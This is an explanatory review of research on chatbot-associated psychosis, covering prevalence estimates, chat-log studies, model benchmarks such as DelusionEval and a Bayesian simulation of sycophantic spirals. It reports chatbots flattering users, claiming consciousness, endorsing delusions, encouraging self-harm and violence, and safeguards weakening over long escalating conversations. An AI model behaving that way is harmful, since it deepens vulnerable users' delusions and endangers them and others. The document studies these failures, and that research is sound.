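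ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these rates meant about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In December 2026 OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. At unchanged rates, the figures would be 840,000 and 1.8 million. But OpenAI appears to have published no newer rates, and both the models and their users have changed since 2025.

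OpenAI uses software to find these conversations, and it warns that searching for something rare in this way will produce many false alarms. Suppose 300 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the software catches 80% of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users. It would report 740 people, or 0.074%, of whom 240 would be genuine cases and 500 would be false alarms. Software that raised no false alarms but caught only half the genuine cases would report 0.07% when the true rate was 0.14%. OpenAI has not published the error rates needed to tell which example is closer to the truth. An outside check looks feasible, since in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce, a research lab that tests AI models, anonymised data on how real users discuss mental health.

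Even a perfect count of users who show signs of psychosis would not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Someone who has had schizophrenia for twenty years and tells ChatGPT about being followed would be included in OpenAI's 0.07%. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects roughly 1 person in 300, or about 0.3%, so people who were already ill could account for OpenAI's entire figure. The figure does show how often ChatGPT replies to someone who may be psychotic, so the quality of those replies matters whatever made the person ill.

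### What young adults and clinicians report

In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed 952 responses. Each person filled in a 21-item questionnaire that screens for early signs of psychosis. About 28% scored high enough to count as at elevated risk. A high score means only that a clinician should take a closer look, and far fewer than 28% will ever become psychotic.

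People who had used generative AI (89% of the sample) scored about the same as those who never had. But among users, 22% of those at elevated risk used a chatbot several times a day, compared with 10% of those at low risk. In the higher-risk group, 46.5% regarded an AI system as a therapist, compared with 22% of the others, and about half regarded one as a friend, compared with 29%. The higher-risk group's sessions were not significantly longer.

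Buck and Maheux also wrote 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI. In the higher-risk group, 24% agreed that AI helped them make sense of secret messages intended only for them, and 17% agreed that it gave them facts about how others were working to harm them. In the lower-risk group, the figures were 7% and 3%. Some of this difference comes from how the groups were selected, because a questionnaire that screens for odd beliefs will pick out people who also report odd beliefs about AI. People without delusions might also agree with several of the statements, such as that AI systems use people's data to influence world events.

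The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show whether chatbots make people more prone to psychosis or people prone to psychosis use chatbots more. It does show that the two are correlated, which affects every other estimate. If people at risk of psychosis use chatbots more, heavy users will develop it more often than light users even if chatbots have no effect.

In January 2026 the *New York Times* published the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, which Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarises. Most of the experiences were negative, though some clinicians praised chatbots as a way to practise skills or as a non-judgemental sounding board. A forensic psychiatrist in California had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies in the previous year, and judged that a chatbot had intensified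 the delusions of two of them before the crime. A psychologist at Vanderbilt had seen seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI.

Seven patients is a lot for one psychologist, given that a search of the whole medical centre's records found 28 over more than three years. The psychologist may see an unusual number of such patients, or the records may have missed many. The newspaper's responses don't show how often such cases occur, because clinicians with a disturbing story are the most likely to reply. The responses also overlap with other evidence, since one patient they describe, who believed that her dead brother was contacting her, is almost certainly Ms A.

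Surveys by professional bodies mainly measure how many patients use AI. As many as 77% of American psychologists told the American Psychological Association that their patients use AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. In JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, about a third of respondents had met a patient who used AI for mental health. If use is this common, a patient's chatbot use is by itself weak evidence of why they fell ill.

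### Scott Alexander's estimate

In *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to estimate how common AI psychosis is in the general population by surveying his readers. He didn't tell them the subject before they took part, so that people with a story to tell would not be over-represented. Of the 4,156 people who responded, about 1.7% said that they or someone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, counting family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends as close.

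To get a rate, Alexander assumed that each reader had 50 relatives and co-workers on top of the 100 friends:

4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people

The readers had reported 77 cases among them, since a few knew of more than one:

77 ÷ 623,400 ≈ 1 in 8,000

Chatbots had been popular for only about a year, so he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

He tested the method by also asking how many people close to the reader had an identical twin or were called Michael, since both rates are known. The survey gave 0.3% for twins, against a known 0.4%, and 1.2% for Michaels, against 1.3%. So the guess of 150 contacts seems sound, and readers can count their friends fairly well. But the test didn't measure whether they can recognise psychosis, which is harder than knowing a friend's name because a delusion may be hidden and a friend with odd opinions may look deluded.

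Small errors also have large effects when the true number is low. If one reader in 200 said yes by mistake, or counted a memorable acquaintance as a close friend, that would produce about 21 of the 77 cases. Alexander accepts that he could also have undercounted, because he would miss anyone whose friends had noticed nothing. He offers his figure only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and he knew of no other when he made it.

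Sixty-six of the descriptions were clear enough to classify. Six of those did not sound psychotic at all, for instance because the person simply treated an AI as a romantic partner. Alexander divided the other 60 as follows:

- 19 people already had a psychotic illness;
- 19 had a major risk factor, such as drug use, an obsession with conspiracy theories or post-traumatic stress disorder;
- 16 had no known risk factor and had become what he calls "crackpottish", with strange ideas but an otherwise normal life;
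- 6 had no known risk factor and now seemed fully psychotic.

He then limited the term to the last group, a tenth of the total, which gave a strict rate of 1 in 100,000 a year. With only six cases, the same method could plausibly have found as few as two or as many as thirteen by chance, which would put the rate between about 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 50,000. Readers may also not have known about a friend's drug use or family history, so some of the six may belong in another group.

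Yet the strict rate could understate the harm, because it leaves out everyone with a known vulnerability. Alexander's strict definition would exclude a case in which a chatbot seriously harmed a person with post-traumatic stress disorder by triggering psychosis. The "crackpottish" group raises a different problem, because people such as Allan Brooks can be harmed without clearly being psychotic.

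Vanderbilt's raters, working from medical notes, found a similar proportion, with three catalyst cases out of 28. Both counts are tiny, but they support Torous's view that chatbots rarely make a previously healthy person psychotic.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

Set side by side, some of the figures look remarkably alike:

| Source | People counted | Period | What counts as a case | Rate |
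|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | Mental health patients at Vanderbilt | 3 years 4 months | Diagnosed psychosis that chatbot use made worse | 0.013% |
| Danish records, delusions only | Psychiatric patients in one region | 2 years 9 months | Notes suggesting that a chatbot may have contributed | 0.02% |
| Danish records, all harms | The same patients | 2 years 9 months | The same, for any psychiatric symptom | 0.07% |
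| OpenAI | Active ChatGPT users | One week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in messages | 0.07% |
| Astral Codex Ten, loose | People close to the blog's readers | About a year | Signs that a friend or relative noticed | 0.012% |
| Astral Codex Ten, strict | The same people | About a year | Full psychosis with no known risk factor | 0.001% |
| Buck and Maheux | Young American users of AI | Time of survey | Agreeing that AI helps explain secret messages | 12% |

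The matches between these figures are coincidental. The Danish 0.07% includes eating disorders and covers nearly three years, while OpenAI's 0.07% covers a single week and does not measure whether ChatGPT caused anything. Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures, but it is close only to the 0.01%, which is a share of messages and so is not comparable with a share of patients.

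The period a figure covers matters as much as its denominator. OpenAI's 0.07% is a weekly figure, but Becker's Behavioral Health reports it as monthly. The yearly figure could range from 0.07%, if the same people show signs every week, to about 3.6%, if different people do each week. OpenAI hasn't published anything that would narrow this range.

Taken at face value, the Vanderbilt figure and Alexander's looser one conflict, even though both are about 1 in 8,000. Alexander's is a yearly rate among ordinary people. Vanderbilt's covers more than three years, so its yearly rate would be about a third as high, though few patients were in care the whole time. Psychiatric patients would then be at lower risk than the friends of Alexander's readers, which is very unlikely because most known cases involve someone with a psychiatric history. Either Vanderbilt's clinicians recorded too few cases, or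 Alexander's readers reported too many, or both.

Differences in definition account for the widest gap. Buck and Maheux found that 12% of young users said AI helped them with secret messages. That is about 900 times the Vanderbilt rate, but hardly any of these users can have been psychotic. Definitions also affect counts of ordinary use. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports on an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations in which the share that concerned mental health depended almost entirely on how the researchers defined it. The share was 0.21% when they counted only conversations in which a real person sought help with a psychological problem.

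### First episodes by coincidence

Some people who use chatbots would become psychotic in any event. A 2019 meta-analysis in *The Lancet Public Health*, led by Hannah Jongsma, put the incidence of psychotic disorders at about 27 new cases per 100,000 people a year. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by August 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If those users fall ill at the same rate as everyone else, and chatbots have no effect at all, the expected number of first episodes among them is:

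1,000,000,000 × 27 ÷ 100,000 = 270,000 a year

That is about 5,200 a week. The figure is rough because incidence varies widely by place and is highest in young adults, who are also keen users of chatbots.

Most of these people would not be heavy users, so fewer would fit the definition of AI-associated psychosis. In Buck and Maheux's survey of young Americans, 10% of the low-risk group and 22% of the higher-risk group used a chatbot several times a day. If the share among these people was in that range, there would be between 27,000 and 59,000 coincidental cases a year. Young Americans probably use chatbots more than most people, but even a share of 1% would mean 2,700 cases a year, far more than all the cases that doctors and journalists have described. Many of these patients would have delusions about the chatbot because it was a large part of their lives when they fell ill.

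If someone becomes psychotic while using ChatGPT heavily, that is almost no evidence that ChatGPT was responsible. A chat log that shows the delusion developing message by message, as Ms A's does, is much better evidence, because coincidence can explain the timing of an illness but not what the chatbot wrote.

Applied to a billion users, Alexander's strict rate would mean 10,000 extra cases of psychosis a year, an increase of less than 4% on the 270,000. A clinic that normally sees 200 new patients with psychosis a year would see about seven more, but its yearly total already varies by about 14 in either direction by chance. Doctors there could therefore notice no surge even if chatbots were making thousands of healthy people psychotic worldwide.

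Alexander's looser rate would mean 125,000 cases a year among a billion users. Most would involve people who were already ill or merely "crackpottish", but up to 52,000 could be new cases of psychosis, an increase of almost a fifth. Countries with good national health registers should be able to detect a rise that large, although they would still have to rule out other causes, such as stronger cannabis.

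To separate cause from coincidence, a study would have to enrol people before they become ill, record how they use chatbots, and compare heavy users with similar people who use them little. A study of the general population would have to be enormous, since only about 27 in 100,000 people have a first episode of psychosis each year. Researchers would need far fewer participants if they recruited people whom clinicians already judge to be at high risk, because a much larger share of them develop psychosis. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients forward in time and collect their chat logs, so that researchers would also no longer depend on what a doctor happened to write down.

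## What chatbots say to users with delusional beliefs

In chat logs from people who say a chatbot harmed them, the chatbot constantly flatters the user and often claims to be conscious. Researchers have also sent delusional messages to newer models, and the results vary widely. In one test from August 2026, the best models endorsed a delusion in at most about 1% of their replies, and the worst in more than 60%.

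### Nineteen chat histories

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. The histories contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Some users came to believe they had found a way to travel faster than light, and others came to believe they were talking to a conscious being. One user began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

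The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something that a user or a chatbot might do in a message. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read every message along with the three before it and scored it from 0 to 10 on each code. A score of 7 usually counted as a match, though codes about harm required a 9. The main results were:

- Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages.
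- The chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of its messages.
- It told users that they or their ideas had grand significance in 37.5% of its messages.
- It was sycophantic in more than 80% of its messages, according to the paper's introduction, or more than 70%, according to its chart.

The sycophancy figure is high partly because the definition is broad. It includes restating the user's message to show understanding, which good listeners also do. Such restatements accounted for 36.3% of chatbot messages.

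Two researchers read every message that the software had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. The researchers also confirmed 82 messages about violence towards others. The chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of these cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. (The encouragement figure appears as 17% in one passage of the paper, probably because it was confused with the discouragement figure.) One user wanted to kill staff at an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterwards.

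Very few people may account for these results. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) went back to the same histories for passages in which a chatbot had assisted violence, and those they selected came from only four users.

The software's labelling of messages is also rough. The team checked it against human judgements of 560 messages, using kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.61 among the human raters and 0.57 between the software and the human majority. The software had already flagged half of the messages. In the other half, drawn at random, it found a match 49 times and the human majority 25 times. It may therefore report some behaviours about twice as often as people would, although the sample is too small to correct any one rate. Agreement on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities was barely better than chance,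 at 0.08.

The way the 19 participants were selected limits what their logs can show. The researchers advertised for people whom chatbots might have harmed, and also received logs through journalists and from the Human Line Project, a support group. They excluded chat histories without signs of delusion, so the selection criteria guaranteed that every participant's history had them. Two histories contain nearly half of all the messages, so any rate calculated across all messages mostly reflects a few people.

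The study also has no logs from a comparison group of equally heavy users who came to no harm, so it can't show which chatbot behaviours distinguish a delusional spiral from a long and harmless conversation. GPT-4o may have claimed to be conscious just as often to people who treated it as a game. The lack of a comparison group also makes the findings about engagement hard to interpret. Conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may keep people chatting, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to turn romantic.

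### Ordinary conversations with Claude

A study at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, started from ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

- reality distortion, where the chatbot could leave the user with false beliefs;
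- value judgement distortion, where the user hands moral judgements over to the chatbot;
- action distortion, where the user lets the chatbot make personal decisions or script personal messages.

The study used the word "potential" because a chat log rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. It rated each kind on four levels, from none to severe. It rated reality distortion as severe if Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information.

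Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, making it the most common of the three at the severe level. In the worst cases, Claude treated technical glitches and chance timing as proof of a conspiracy against the user, with phrases such as "SMOKING GUN", or confirmed that the user was a prophet or a god. It more often validated a user's existing beliefs than invented new ones. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on it. They regard this as a minimum, since people seldom return to a chatbot to report what happened next.

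The rate varies greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of all use. A chatbot that people use mainly for companionship could therefore have a much higher overall rate.

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) calls Anthropic's 0.076% comparable to OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. But Anthropic's figure is a share of conversations, based on what the chatbot wrote, while OpenAI's is a share of users, based on what they wrote.

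Anthropic used its own models to judge its own product, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the conversations are private. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest. The second model's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a conversation that people rated moderate and Claude rated severe still counted as agreement. The true rate of severe cases could therefore be well above or below 0.076%.

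Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate set of conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. OpenAI ran into this danger of training on approval with its GPT-4o update. The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. But the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed, and the researchers do not attribute the rise to any model.

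### Four ways to test a model

Real chat logs are a poor way to compare models because different people wrote to different chatbots. Four teams avoided this problem by sending the same messages to each model they tested, though their methods differed.

The simplest test uses single messages. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 79 prompts based on a standard clinical interview for psychosis risk, each paired with a control prompt of similar length and structure but no psychotic content. In late August 2025 they entered all 158 into three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-5, GPT-4o and the free version. Clinicians rated the 474 replies blind, from 0 for completely appropriate to 2 for completely inappropriate. When the two main raters differed by a point, Shen and colleagues used the lower score, which favoured the chatbot.

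Nicholls and colleagues tested how a long shared history affects a chatbot's replies to a delusional user. A researcher had played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually decides that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5. By the end, the chatbot had named itself Anima, claimed to be conscious and was helping Lee log evidence. The team gave five other models the full conversation, its first 50 turns or no history, presenting the chatbot's side as the model's own. They then added a test message from Lee, such as a plan to stop psychiatric medication or cut off his family. Human raters scored 195 replies from 0 to 3 for both risk and safety, without knowing which model had written them. Risk covered behaviours such as accepting or adding to the delusion, and safety covered behaviours such as questioning it or suggesting outside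 help.

For the third test, *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a stressed and sleepless user who grows increasingly suspicious of technology. Four trained psychology students rated each reply on a four-stage scale, from naive engagement to a settled view of the situation as a clinical problem. They also marked replies that advised the user to limit or stop talking to chatbots. The students' agreement on that item was poor at first, so two coders went over it again with a stricter definition.

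*DelusionEval* is the only one of the four to use real conversations. Moore and colleagues took 677 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the histories of 18 of the 19 users, choosing each because it contained a clear example of one of 16 chatbot behaviours. Some excerpts were used for more than one behaviour, so only 589 are unique. A model receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply, which GPT-5.1 then scores. The test then continues from the original transcript, so the model's reply doesn't affect later messages. The team ran the test on 16 models from five developers.

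### How far newer models have improved

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%, in a test using prompts likely to elicit them. Three weeks later, Shen and colleagues found no matching improvement on psychotic prompts. All three versions of ChatGPT did far worse on these than on the control prompts. Amandeep Jutla, a team member, said in PsyPost's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* that GPT-4o and GPT-5 did not differ statistically. GPT-5 did better than the free version, however, according to a JAMA Network news release (2026).

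The "26 times" in that headline is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread as a ratio of rates. If a chatbot answered 5% of control prompts badly, odds 26 times as high would mean it answered about 58% of the psychotic prompts badly, nearly 12 times the control rate.

OpenAI's result and Shen's are compatible, because a model can stop flattering people and still accept their delusions. Nicholls and colleagues scored praise separately from acceptance of the delusion, and found that praise was not consistently associated with risk. In some of the most harmful replies, the model offered no praise and treated Lee's premise as true.

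OpenAI changed GPT-5 again in October 2025. The share of replies that met the company's standards rose from 27% to 92% in its own automated grading of difficult mental health conversations. Shen and colleagues ran their test before this change. *ChatGPT unwittingly reinforces users' psychotic ideations*, in Psychiatric News, reports that they acknowledged OpenAI had released at least two newer versions since their test.

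Later tests by outsiders do show a large improvement. Nicholls and colleagues tested five models in December 2025. GPT-5.2 had an average risk score of 0.12, compared with 1.51 for the original GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well, at 0.26. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.60 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 1.91, although both were only weeks old. On safety, GPT-5.2 scored 2.35 and Claude 2.41, while none of the others scored above 0.64. GPT-5.2 apologised to Lee for some of the chatbot messages in his history, which an early GPT-5 had written only three months before.

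The models failed in different ways. When Lee wrote that death would be a transformation, GPT-4o and Grok encouraged him. Gemini argued against it, but only within the logic of the simulation, so its argument would have failed if Lee had decided that Gemini misunderstood the simulation's rules. It likewise urged him to keep taking his mood stabilisers, saying they protected his ability to catalogue glitches. All five models told him to consult the prescriber before stopping them. GPT-4o had given worse advice about olanzapine to the man who had taken psilocybin. Developers may have since trained their models on that danger, or his conversation may have gone differently.

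*DelusionEval* includes 16 models, the latest from spring 2026. The table shows the percentage of replies that displayed each behaviour for 12 of them. Each column uses only the excerpts chosen for that behaviour. Higher figures are worse in the first three columns and better in the last.

| Model | Endorses delusion | Claims sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
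| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1 | 40.8 | 47.7 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2 | 32.6 | 24.2 | 28.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
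| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9 | 57.1 | 51.2 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, but the later GPT-5.4 almost never did. Google's larger model improved between versions, with its endorsement rate falling from 59.8% to 32.1%, but the rate for its small Flash-Lite model rose from 47.7% to 61.9%. Larger models were not reliably safer, and letting a model reason at length before replying made little difference. Alibaba's small Qwen model rarely endorsed delusions but also rarely discouraged self-harm.

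In the original transcripts, the chatbot endorsed the delusion in 85.4% of replies to these excerpts. That figure is not a fair baseline for measuring progress, because the researchers picked the excerpts for their poor replies, and new replies would usually look better even from the same model. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, endorsed the delusion in 36.7% of cases when it answered the same messages again. Comparisons between models that all generated new replies do not have this problem.

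Sterna and colleagues found that newer models recognised the user's illness sooner, and they sorted the results into four types:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the situation as a clinical problem by day 3 and advised the user to step away from the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days. They call this premature.
- The two versions of GPT-5.1 recognised the problem on days 7 and 14 but offered themselves as the helper, and never advised the user to step away.
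- Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised it only between days 21 and 26.
- Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did, and went on engaging with the delusion.

The paper's summary of the four types does not include Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. They recognised the problem on days 5 and 6, and advised the user to step away on more than 20 days. The change at Anthropic was abrupt, since Sonnet 4 never recognised the problem.

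Which company does best depends on the test. Claude leads in the 30-day test and ties with GPT-5.2 in Lee's case, but in *DelusionEval* Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed delusions ten times as often as GPT-5.4. The tests used different versions of the models, but differences between the conversations may explain more of the variation. Lee ends up in an obvious crisis, whereas many of the real excerpts in *DelusionEval* are love talk or mystical storytelling, which a model could mistake for fiction. In its written reasoning, the larger Qwen model often justified a harmful reply by calling the conversation creative writing or role-play. In the test with Lee, Grok sometimes noted in its reasoning that he seemed to be role-playing, but it never asked him whether he was.

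Together, the tests show that OpenAI and Anthropic made their chatbots much safer for deluded users during late 2025. Google's results were mixed, and xAI's models were among the worst in both tests that included them. All four companies have since released newer models, so the rankings may be out of date. Nicholls and colleagues conclude that the harm is a "preventable alignment failure", a description that matters for the dispute over catastrophic risk.

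### Whether safeguards weaken in long conversations

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier messages. If it has already agreed that reality is a simulation, it is likely to agree again. People who want to get past a model's safeguards exploit this by starting with innocent requests and escalating. A deluded user may escalate in much the same way without meaning to.

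In Lee's case, two of the five models gave riskier responses when they had more of the conversation history. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after all 116. When asked about its inner life, GPT-4o denied being conscious if it had no history, but after the full history it described itself as an emergent mind that Lee had helped to create. Gemini 3 Pro's risk score rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok's was already 1.65 on the first message.

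The two safer models became safer as conversations grew longer. GPT-5.2's risk score fell from 0.33 with no history to 0.04 after 50 turns, and its safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71. When Lee claimed in his first message to be an administrator of reality, the model treated the claim as a metaphor and offered to help turn it into a creative manifesto. After 50 turns, it refused to help him design experiments on reality and warned that his interpretations were becoming fixed. A long conversation can therefore help a good model respond more safely, because it contains evidence that the user is ill.

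*DelusionEval* suggests the opposite, even for a model as strong as GPT-5.4. Moore and colleagues put up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before the usual excerpt. With 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviours by about 4 percentage points and the rate of romantic or friendly ones by about 6, even after the researchers adjusted for how often the chatbot in the earlier messages had behaved the same way. They found no clear effect on sycophancy or assistance with harm. They tested no other model at these lengths, partly because of the cost.

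These findings may be consistent. Lee's test starts with no earlier messages, so the first 50 turns give a model most of the evidence it needs to recognise an illness. The excerpts in *DelusionEval* already include up to 20 messages, and the messages before them may add more pressure to play along than new evidence. Claude Opus 4.5's safety scores fit this explanation. They rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 after 116, when the model sometimes told Lee that parts of the delusion were real to talk him out of acting on them. However, GPT-5.2 held steady, and a single invented conversation is weak evidence for a general rule.

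The 30-day test can't settle the question, because the user's messages become more alarming as the conversation gets longer. A model that recognises the illness on day 22 may be responding to that day's message rather than to the 21 before it.

Safeguards weaken over a long conversation in some models but not in all. No test has come close to the length of the longest conversations on record. One of these, in the 19 histories, has 5,067 messages, more than ten times as many as the longest conversation in any of the four tests.

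### What simulated users and model graders may miss

Most researchers have relied on invented users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025), an early example, tested eight models in scripted 12-turn conversations and used another model to grade the replies. In other tests, a language model also plays the user. Nicholls and colleagues had a person play Lee because they doubt that a model can reproduce the experience of someone in crisis or stay coherent in the role for long.

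Neither test can show whether challenging a delusion would have helped, because the user's messages do not depend on the tested model's replies. *DelusionEval* uses real messages, which are more convincing, but those users were answering the original chatbot. The user in the 30-day script deteriorates on schedule however good the advice is. A blunt correction might drive a real person away, or to another chatbot.

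Model graders can score thousands of replies, but they can also overrate replies, miss harms that a clinician would notice and penalise harmless replies. In *DelusionEval*, a model congratulated a user who announced 30 days of sobriety, and the grader recorded the reply as positive affirmation, which counts towards the sycophancy score. The grader, GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4, which had some of the best results, both come from OpenAI, and language models may favour text that resembles their own. The human raters gave GPT-5.2 low risk scores, which suggests that OpenAI's improvement is real but cannot confirm the exact size of GPT-5.4's lead.

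Researchers usually test a model through a developer's interface, while the public uses an app that adds standing instructions and sometimes memories of earlier chats. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Moore and colleagues think the missing instructions and memories may be one reason GPT-4o behaved better in their test than in the original conversations.

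Only Shen and colleagues included messages from users with no sign of psychosis, so false alarms could not be counted in the other three tests. Many users would soon learn to ignore a model that urged every tired and worried person to see a psychiatrist, but such a model would do well in those three tests.

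## Whether a chatbot's agreement causes false beliefs

Some researchers have theorised that a chatbot's agreement can lead even a perfectly logical person into a false belief. In randomised experiments on ordinary adults, agreeable chatbots often left people surer that they were right, but did not reliably push their opinions or decisions to extremes.

### How true facts can mislead

An invented example shows how agreement could mislead without a single lie. Suppose there are ten true facts about a claim, five in favour and five against, and each one doubles or halves the odds that the claim is true. A user starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. If she hears all ten facts, she ends up back at 50%. But a chatbot that reports only the five favourable ones raises her odds to

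2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1,

which is a probability of 32/33, or about 97%. She did the arithmetic correctly, and her only mistake was to take the five facts for a fair sample.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, turned this idea into a simulated conversation. Their user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50%. In the simulation they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

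1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately receives two new facts, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. The chatbot does not know the truth itself.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it is sycophantic, and makes whichever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the report is true. Otherwise it is impartial, and honestly reports one of the two facts at random.
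4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule:

new odds of danger = old odds × P(report if vaccines are dangerous) ÷ P(report if vaccines are safe)

In the basic version, the user assumes the chatbot is always impartial. An alarming report therefore multiplies her estimated odds of danger by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and a reassuring one divides them by 1.5.

Chandra and colleagues define a delusional spiral as growing confidence in the falsehood, and call it catastrophic if the user reaches 99% confidence, or odds of 99 to 1, within 100 rounds. Each extra alarming report multiplies her odds by 1.5, so she must hear 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones to pass that threshold (1.5^12 is about 130). With an impartial chatbot, fewer than 1 user in 100 would reach it by chance.

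A sycophantic chatbot makes this far more likely, though it does not aim to convince her of anything. If a few early reports happen to be alarming, she voices the fear more often, and the chatbot responds with more alarming reports, which strengthen the fear further. When π is 1, half of all users end up certain of the falsehood, because the chatbot's reports don't depend on the truth. In 10,000 conversations at each level of π, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, even when π was only 0.1. A chatbot that made random claims at the same rate caused fewer spirals, so agreement adds to the danger posed by false statements.

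### Why truthfulness and warnings are not enough

In the simulation, preventing the chatbot from making anything up reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which of its two facts to report. At least one of the two is alarming in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²), so a user who voices the fear to a truthful but fully sycophantic chatbot hears alarming news that often, compared with 40% of the time from an impartial one. If the chatbot is sycophantic only half the time, the figure is still 52%, so her fear will tend to grow even though most of the facts point the other way. A half-sycophantic chatbot also helps a user who voices the true view to reach the truth faster, because it gives her reassuring news 72% of the time, compared with 60% from an impartial one.

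The other remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues simulated an informed user who knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its reports, but not how often it is sycophantic. She estimates that during the conversation, and trusts the chatbot less if it keeps agreeing with her. Catastrophic spirals became much rarer, but for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5 they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5, the flattery was so obvious that she soon learned to ignore it.

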